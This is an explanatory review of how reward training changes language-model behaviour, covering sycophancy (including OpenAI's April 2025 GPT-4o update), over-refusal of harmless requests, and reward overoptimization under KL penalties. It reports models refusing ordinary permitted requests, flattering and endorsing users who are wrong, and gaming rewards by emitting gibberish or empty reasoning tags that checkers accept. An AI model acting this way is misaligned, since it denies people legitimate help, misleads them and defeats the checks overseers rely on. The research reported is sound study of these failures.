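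Many developers now use language models instead of human raters as judges, so the judge's instructions can become the source of the reward for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their instructions to Claude did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The social harmony rubric, for example, favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

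The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO for 1,000 updates. For each of 20 values, they did one run with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the runs that emphasized the values and 36.9% in those that emphasized their opposites, compared with 37.9% in a run with a neutral judge. The average gap between paired runs grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 updates to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6.0 points.

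The effect is modest, given that the researchers chose these 20 values because they were likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. A random selection of 20 others gave differences in both directions. Still, the difference was positive for all 20 chosen values by update 250 and kept growing, so a longer run might have produced a larger difference. Before training, a developer can check the rubric for phrases that reward validation or deference, and add a statement that a polite correction of a false claim deserves full marks.

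### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy after a training change is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback and memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this kind of data, in which people rate answers to their own prompts, produces more sycophancy. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

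Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but several changes together can make a reward favor flattery even if none of them does so alone. Suppose the original reward scores a correction one point higher than flattery, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.4 points toward flattery. Any one change leaves the correction ahead by 0.6 points, but all three together put flattery ahead by 0.2.

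The combined update also passed most of OpenAI's checks. Its evaluations on fixed prompts looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

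User approval was a poor check on this update because the training had rewarded user approval. If users rate flattery highly, it will also score well in a comparison test based on their ratings. An independent check needs prompts where the developer has determined beforehand that the user is wrong.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior or personality problems, even when the evidence is only qualitative, and planned early trials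 with volunteers.

The case is good evidence that a change in training can make a widely used model much more sycophantic within one update. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish results from training the model without the thumbs-up reward.

### How often models endorse users, and how users respond

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. The models also endorsed the user in 47% of cases when given statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal actions.

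A third test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose only posts on which the community had decided against the writer, so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Some individual readers presumably would have too, so the 51% overstates the difference between a model and a typical person.

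Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects on users. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed their conduct or did not. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Across the three experiments, participants who received sycophantic replies felt 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, and were 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. Neither a warmer style nor a label attributing the reply to a person instead of an AI significantly changed these effects.

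Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A reward built from such ratings would favor endorsing the user, so the experiments support one step in the explanation of how reward training causes sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues tested finished products and did not compare each with its own reference model, so their results do not show that reward fine-tuning caused the endorsement in the 11 models. The endorsement could also come from pretraining on web text, from the examples in supervised fine-tuning, or from what developers ask of an assistant.

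### Rewards that reduce sycophancy

Reward training does not always produce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favored correction for most of their prompts. But even an error-free reward can make agreement more common if users' suggestions are usually right, as in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI described a reward meant to encourage good conduct more broadly. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of that data with synthetic conversations, each with its own grading criteria for one of 15 traits. The traits included truthfulness, openness to correction, and firmness in a conflict without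 escalating it or giving in.

The second model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside its training data, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The areas that improved included sycophancy, which was measured with a set of questions that Perez and colleagues published in 2022.

In one published example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine (a sedative) that week, says that no doctor is needed, and asks for calming films. The model with standard training suggests some films. The other model's response contradicts the user's claim about not needing a doctor. It warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and recommends medical advice before suggesting films.

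Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a third model on the same new conversations, but with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions, to separate the effect of the trait reward from that of the conversations. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model trained with the trait reward improved on seven. The ten did not include the sycophancy test, so the evidence that the trait reward itself reduced sycophancy is indirect. The comparison also shows only how the added training differed from standard training and does not measure how far either model drifted from its starting point.

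The trait reward raised the refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. Some of those evaluations contain requests that a model should refuse, but the rise in everyday conversations is harder to justify. The additional refusals do not explain most of the improvement, because the model with trait training still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only the cases in which neither model refused.

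## Refusal rate

The trait reward that Jagadeesh and colleagues used to reduce sycophancy also nearly doubled refusals in everyday conversations. Reward training can shift the refusal rate in either direction, and refusal is harder to judge than length or flattery because it is right for some prompts and wrong for others.

A reward for harmlessness scores refusals of harmful requests highly, so by the covariance rule these refusals become more common. The rule does not cover harmless requests outside the training data, but the same parameters produce the responses to those requests too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work by Lu and colleagues in which refusals spread to harmless prompts that were close to toxic ones, as measured by the inner product of their gradients. A gradient here is the direction the parameters must move to make a given response more likely. If the gradients for refusing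 two prompts point in similar directions, teaching the model to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other. A model trained to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone may therefore also refuse a toxicology student's question about a poison.

Training on mathematics, programming or search can instead lower the refusal rate. Almost none of the prompts warrant refusal, so the reward does nothing to maintain it, and updates that favor attempting the task may make refusal less likely.

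### Two rates instead of one

Suppose a test set has 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones:

| Refusals | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (200) | 180 (90%) | 140 (70%) |
| Harmless requests (800) | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| All requests (1,000) | 220 (22%) | 220 (22%) |

The model has become worse on both kinds of request, and the overall rate has not changed.

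*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 finished models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they fulfilled harmful ones. Refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%. Airavata, the model with the highest rate, still fulfilled 11.7% of harmful requests.

A model can have a low refusal rate on harmful requests without fulfilling them. In tests for *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), Anthropic's models often answered unsafe prompts by pointing the user to sources of support. The automatic classifier counted these responses as engaging with the request, although they did not provide what the user had asked for. It makes sense to count harmful answers directly as well as refusals.

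### How harmlessness rewards cause over-refusal

Early assistants often refused anything that looked dangerous. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI's earlier policy was to refuse outright any prompt that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. They consider this policy appropriate for early models such as GPT-4 at its 2023 launch, but too blunt for later ones.

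Flawed preference data can make a model far more cautious than its developers intended. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a PPO run at OpenAI after which the policy refused every harmless request in the test set. Human annotators had rated responses to safety-related prompts, and the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. These ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. On harmless requests, the reward model scored refusals almost as high as helpful answers, so the policy lost very little reward by refusing everything. Mu and colleagues corrected the data by adding a badly rated refusal to every harmless prompt.

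Recent reasoning models also drift toward over-refusal, but by very different amounts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained four models using GRPO with a safety reward. They measured harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and refusals on the harmless prompts of XSTest:

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
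|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% → 32.6% | 0.8% → 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 27.7% | 0.4% → 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.0% → 31.9% | 1.2% → 6.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 18.8% | 0.4% → 25.6% |

The more a model's harmful answers declined, the more its refusals of harmless prompts increased. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and Qwen3-4B gave more harmful answers than before on another test. Still, the pattern is consistent with the idea that a model learning to refuse harmful prompts also starts to refuse harmless ones.

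Chen and colleagues also explain why the same reward can teach one model much more than another. GRPO learns about safety only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe responses. If each response is safe with probability p, a group of G responses contains both kinds with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each response has probability p of being safe, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both safe and unsafe responses when p is 0.5, but only an 8% chance when p is 0.01. In one paper's preliminary runs, half of the groups contained only unsafe responses and so provided no signal for updating the policy.

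Safety training methods that make models about equally safe can differ widely in how much they increase refusals of harmless prompts. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared two methods that left models about equally safe on HarmBench. The original model refused 53% of the 1,000 hardest harmless prompts in OR-Bench. One method raised this to 66% and the other to 99%.

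Adding harmless prompts to training can limit unnecessary refusals. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that when a model was trained only on harmful prompts with a safety reward, the reward soon stopped rising and responses became very short. Mixing in ordinary requests with a separate reward for helpfulness reduced unnecessary refusals and kept the model safe. Chen and colleagues likewise used different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, applied a KL penalty only on the harmless ones, and gave the model examples of safe responses to harmful requests. Their four models refused between 0.4% and 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and three of them gave fewer harmful answers on HarmBench than under plain GRPO.

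### What unrelated training does to refusals

Training for helpfulness alone can make a model safer. Mu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy on helpfulness data that contained no unsafe requests, and the policy produced less unsafe content than the supervised model it started from. They suggest that the data encouraged politeness, which may go along with safety. But a larger policy trained the same way still produced unsafe content in about 31% of its responses to unsafe prompts from real users.

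The most direct evidence for verifiable rewards comes from *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' responses to five sets of harmful instructions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming. The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, while supervised training on reasoning examples raised it by 24.8 points.

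The average hides a difference between models. These are the rates of harmful answers on the largest set, which has 1,000 instructions:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
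| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

The large declines in harmful answers come from a mathematics model that initially gave them most of the time. The instruction-tuned models started out safer, and all of them gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning. Only the 32-billion-parameter model's increase is clearly larger than sampling error, and the four smaller sets show no consistent change for these models. "Nearly unchanged" is therefore a fairer summary than "improved". The figures count harmful answers, so they do not show how often the models refused.

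Cho and colleagues support their result with the covariance rule. If a response's chance of earning the reward is unrelated to its safety, the KL-regularized optimum does not change average safety. A mathematics reward that is zero for every response to a harmful request meets this condition. But the optimum is defined separately for each prompt, whereas an update to a real model affects its responses to all prompts, so the theorem cannot rule out the increase in the 32-billion-parameter model.

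Supervised training on long reasoning damages refusal much more, and the reasoning itself seems to be the main cause. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared training with and without reasoning traces on the same mathematics problems and final solutions. Harmful answers increased much more with the traces. The share of responses to harmful requests that contained reasoning to justify answering was 6.3% before training, 31.0% after training without traces, and 67.3% after training with them. Many developers put a supervised stage like this before reinforcement learning, so changes in refusal, too, have to be measured from the reference model.

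Ordinary tests can miss a loss of safety in agents. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for answering factual questions using a search tool. Refusal scores on harmful requests, on a 0–100 scale, rose slightly from 91.8 to 92.5 for a Qwen model and from 96.2 to 97.1 for a Llama model. But under a stress test, the trained models were considerably less safe than the originals. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which favors search queries that closely match the user's request. Even without the stress test, the trained Llama model sent harmful search queries in 57.1% of cases, so an evaluation of an agent has to cover its actions as well as its final answer.

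Unrelated training can also make a model refuse more. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models with matching instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models declined to judge 0.52% of short ethical scenarios, while reasoning models trained by supervised fine-tuning declined to judge 82.73%. Reasoning models trained with GRPO also declined more often than the instruction-tuned models, but they were less likely to decline questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would have been sensible. Neither kind of question was a request for harmful help.

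*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found substantially fewer default refusals in newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors. The comparison does not isolate the cause of the decline, and developers may well have intended it.

### Rule-based rewards

Mu and colleagues wanted to control refusals more precisely than human ratings allowed. They broke the desired behavior down into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "complies with the request". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

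reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

where φᵢ is one of these estimated probabilities, or a combination of them, and wᵢ is its weight. Separate rules specify the best response for requests that call for a firm refusal, a sympathetic refusal or full compliance. To find the weights, the researchers generated good and bad responses to each prompt and adjusted the weights until the good ones scored higher by a margin. There are only about 20 weights for each type of request, so this takes minutes on a laptop. People had to label just 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the instructions to the grading model.

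Human evaluators then compared three large policies. The policy trained on human safety ratings used the corrected data.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards removed more than half of the unsafe responses and added about one percentage point of over-refusal, while human ratings removed all of the unsafe responses but added more than 13 points. The rules offer a better balance, but a developer who cannot accept any unsafe responses might still choose the human ratings. The rules can also correct an overcautious reward model. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety ratings made a medium-sized policy refuse 16 percentage points fewer harmless requests.

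Rules have an advantage over preference data because they apply directly to whatever the policy writes. If the policy refuses a harmless request during training, its reward falls even if no annotator saw a similar refusal. The approach depends on a capable grader, and over-refusal increased when Mu and colleagues used smaller grading models.

### From refusals to safe partial answers

Many requests have both harmless and harmful uses, and a choice between full compliance and refusal suits them badly. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety training so that the reward depends on what the response contains. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, one grader gives the response a score s for safety and another gives a score h for helpfulness, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

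r = h · s

An unsafe answer with s = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it might get 0.1. A response that declines the dangerous part, explains why and offers a safe alternative might get 0.5. On a harmless request, a full answer can get 1 while a bare refusal still gets 0.1, so the same formula discourages over-refusal. But if the safety grader mistakenly gives a harmless answer a safety score of 0.4, the policy gets more reward for redirecting the user.

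Yuan and colleagues tested the method by comparing two models similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. The method made responses to ambiguous requests safer and kept safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Among the safe responses to malicious requests, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, because the model offered warnings and alternatives instead of just refusing.

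Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. But the new model gave unsafe responses slightly more often to malicious requests for help with illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think these were probably less severe.

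OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. In the human evaluation, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than the earlier o3 (90% against 85%) and was more often the more helpful model. On prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the method.

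### The trade-off in Beam

Reflection reported that its Beam model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. The test conversations covered 15 kinds of harm, and about half were adversarial. Beam had the highest rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests among the open-weight models compared, but its results depended heavily on how clear the request was:

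| Type of request | Desired response | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Answer | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but harmless | Answer | 70.8% |
| Ambiguous but harmful | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

The strict scoring counts a general answer to a harmful request as a failure even if it leaves out every dangerous detail, so a model trained to give safe partial answers would look worse on this test than it is. The harmless requests were also unusually difficult because they all concerned sensitive subjects. On 100,000 ordinary user prompts, Beam refused 2.3% and redirected 1.1%, which is similar to other open-weight models.

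Reflection trained a separate safety model on five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward raised that model's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered its answers to harmless ones by 10.5%. Reflection then trained the final model to imitate both the safety model and one trained for general capability. This step lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the share of harmless requests answered fell from about 83% to 74% and then rose to 81.5%, so measuring only the final model would have missed most of the change.

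### How predictable the direction is

A safety reward reliably increases refusals of harmful requests, provided the model already refuses them sometimes. It usually increases refusals of harmless requests too, by an amount that depends on the mix of training prompts and on the model. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts that called for refusal to prompts that called for compliance and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. In Reflection's early experiments, increasing the safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, while its success on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

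Before training, a developer can compare the average reward of refusals and answers, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, answers need to score clearly higher. Mu and colleagues' first reward model had a gap near zero on these prompts, and its policy refused everything, even though the covariance rule predicts no change for such a gap. The pressure to refuse harmful requests probably spread to harmless ones because the reward there did not favor answering.

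When a model is trained on tasks unrelated to refusal, the reward is of little use for predicting how the refusal rate will change, because few of the responses it scores are refusals. The best guess is that reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming changes the rate slightly, in either direction, and that supervised training on long reasoning makes the model seriously less safe. Agents trained to use tools need separate tests, because their written refusals can stay the same while their actions become less safe.

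## KL penalties and early stopping

Developers commonly use a KL penalty or early stopping to limit drift without changing the reward. Early stopping means ending training while the reward is still rising, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. The KL penalty and early stopping both restrict how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether or not the movement is wanted.

### How far a property can move on a KL budget

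Suppose again that 30% of the reference model's responses have some property, that each of these earns a reward of 1.0, and that every other response earns 0.5. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies the property's odds by exp(0.5/β):

| β | Prevalence at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 76% | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.11 |

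A stronger penalty shrinks the drift, but no value of β reverses it, because exp(0.5/β) is always above 1. The direction can depend on β only when rewards vary within the two groups, as in the earlier example with rare high scores. Raising β would hold back a desirable property, such as clear explanations, exactly as much as lists if both had the same starting prevalence and the same half-point lead in reward.

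The last column shows, in nats, how little divergence it takes to make a common property universal. If nothing else about the responses changes, a property with prevalence p requires −log p nats, which is 1.2 for a prevalence of 30%. Best-of-16 sampling already uses about 1.8 nats. A KL budget that looks tight can therefore be large enough for a common property to spread to every response.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if rewards under the reference model have a roughly normal spread σ, the average reward can rise by at most σ · √(2 · KL). The proof works for any other measure with such a spread. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, a KL of half a nat allows the average length to move by up to 100 tokens, and two nats allow 200. For a yes-or-no property, the frequency can rise by at most √(KL/2).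 At β = 0.5 in the table, this limit is 24.7 percentage points, and the property rises by 23.8. A reward that favors one property can therefore move it nearly as far as the KL allows.

Some changes also add less to the KL penalty than others. In GRPO the penalty adds up over tokens, and *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) points out that this favors concentrating change in a few of them. Its example is a reward for agreeing with the majority of the sampled answers. The policy can gain a lot of reward by always giving the same short final answer, which adds little to the penalty, while its reasoning stays nearly the same.

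The usual penalty also barely increases when the policy stops writing some kinds of response. It averages the log-ratio over the policy's responses, which makes it a "reverse" KL. The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead, so it becomes large when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model would give. If the property in the example rises from 99% to 99.99%, the reverse KL increases only from 1.14 to 1.20, while the forward KL increases from 2.6 to 5.8. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during training and found that a larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL but reduced the forward KL much more slowly. The policy could collapse onto a few "shortcut" responses without a high penalty, as long as the reference model sometimes produced them. This is one reason to measure variety separately, even in a run with a strong penalty.

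### How true reward rises and then falls

By 2022, researchers had often seen policies get worse when trained too hard against a reward model, but human labels were too expensive to measure the effect carefully. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models, using PPO or best-of-N.

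The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fit the true score:

best-of-N: true reward = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: true reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the true reward under best-of-N peaks at 6.25 nats and returns to its starting level at 25 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and confirmed it up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats.

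Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. A policy five times as large gained less from training but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs with different KL penalty strengths, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty made a run settle at a shorter distance, which a developer could also have reached by stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the smaller reward model's score without measurably improving the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This indirect restraint seemed to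 cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

A property that raters overvalue can drift from the first update, while the proxy score and the true score are both still rising. The reward model that supplied the true score was itself trained on human ratings, so if those raters liked flattery, flattery would raise that score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people really want.

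*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for DPO and related methods. The PPO formula fit them well, with GPT-4's judgments used as the measure of true quality. In the same experiments, small policies and policies with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A strong penalty may therefore reduce the total movement while increasing the share that goes into longer answers. Singhal and colleagues' tests do not settle how common this is, since tripling the penalty nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers but hardly changed the length of the others.

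In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the true reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their theory implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm itself, so ten times as much preference data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. They used best-of-N and an approximation of the KL-regularized optimum instead of training policies. Because PPO uses KL less efficiently, the figure indicates how slowly the budget should grow but not how large it should be.

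Overoptimization can also begin abruptly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems, using a small fine-tuned language model to check its answers. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. The two scores agreed until about the 450th iteration, when the training reward rose above GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output single symbols and gibberish that the checker accepted. The scores did not diverge when a rule-based checker was used instead.

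### Large errors at a small divergence

A KL penalty protects against errors in the reward only if extreme errors are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as true value plus error and consider how fast the probability of a large error falls as the error grows. It falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

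Suppose the chance of a reward error above x is 1/x². Errors above 1,000 have a probability of one in a million. They average 2,000, so a policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 responses also raises the average reward by about 20, but at a divergence of only 0.001 nats. With ever larger and rarer errors, a policy can reach any average reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same rise of 20 would take at least 200 nats.

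They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit. They concede that the independence assumption seems false in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates length makes errors that depend on the response's content.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses written by a Llama model looked approximately normal. Scores of random token strings were also mostly consistent with light tails, although one model's were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high rewards. If 1% of responses used the best string they found, the KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart is therefore an unlikely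 explanation for ordinary drift in models like these, but the tests covered only two models, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur when the reward has a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer.

A failure of this kind might affect only one response in 10,000, so it would hardly change the average of any property. The place to look for it is among the highest-scoring responses in each batch.

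### Replacing KL with a chi-squared penalty

KL is lenient toward rare responses because it grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely adds 6.9 to the average, and one that has become a million times as likely adds only 13.8. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = E[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1

with the average taken over the policy's responses. In the heavy-tailed example, both policies have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, so moving to ever rarer errors no longer makes them cheaper. (Still heavier tails would defeat this penalty as well.)

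Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this divergence. Let ρ be the correlation between the reward used in training and the true reward among the reference model's responses. Measuring gains in standard deviations under the reference model,

true gain ≥ (training gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

If ρ is 0.8 and the training reward rises by one standard deviation, a chi-squared divergence of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.33. At a divergence of 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The formula also suggests that the penalty can be weaker when the correlation is higher.

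In their language-model experiment, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the training reward. The reference model scored 16.37 on the true reward. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so the clearer advantages of chi-squared were steadier results and less sensitivity to the choice of coefficient. The experiment did not compare against an early checkpoint from the unpenalized run, so the result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding about early stopping.

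Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, likewise argue that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization in DPO. They change one line of the DPO loss to introduce the chi-squared divergence and prove that the resulting method is robust to overoptimization.

For agents, what the penalty compares may matter more than its formula. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies to control simulated traffic, epidemics and blood sugar, where small changes in individual actions could add up to very different situations. In the blood-sugar simulation, penalizing changes in the situations reached led to improvement over the reference policy, but penalizing changes in the choice of action did not.

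A chi-squared penalty does little to stop an already common property from spreading. Raising a property from 30% of outputs to all of them takes a chi-squared divergence of only 2.3, compared with 99 for a property that starts at 1%. The penalty therefore guards against gibberish and rare exploits, but lists or mild flattery could still spread.

### Training without a penalty

Many recent recipes for training on verifiable rewards omit the KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that a rule-based checker remains accurate however far the policy moves, and that dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation the reference model needs. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for such training, adds that a policy learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, calls the omission common practice and says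 it caused neither overoptimization nor instability.

Training stability without a KL penalty varies between tasks, however. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without the penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. This weak penalty did not stop reward hacking. The model sometimes left its reasoning section empty, and when the developers added a reward for length, it sometimes earned the reward by repeating empty tags. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a penalty when reward arrived only at the end of a task. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the policy, which steadies the updates but does not keep the policy near its original behavior.

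The argument for dropping the penalty also assumes that the checker is right. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study checkers that accept some wrong answers, such as programs that pass the tests but fail on other inputs. They prove that the training record would look the same whether or not all the accepted answers were correct. No method that uses only this record, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. Auditing a sample of accepted answers to establish whether they are correct helps. In an experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

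Training without a KL penalty does not necessarily move a policy far from its starting point. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and others with GRPO, which used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models lost much of theirs.

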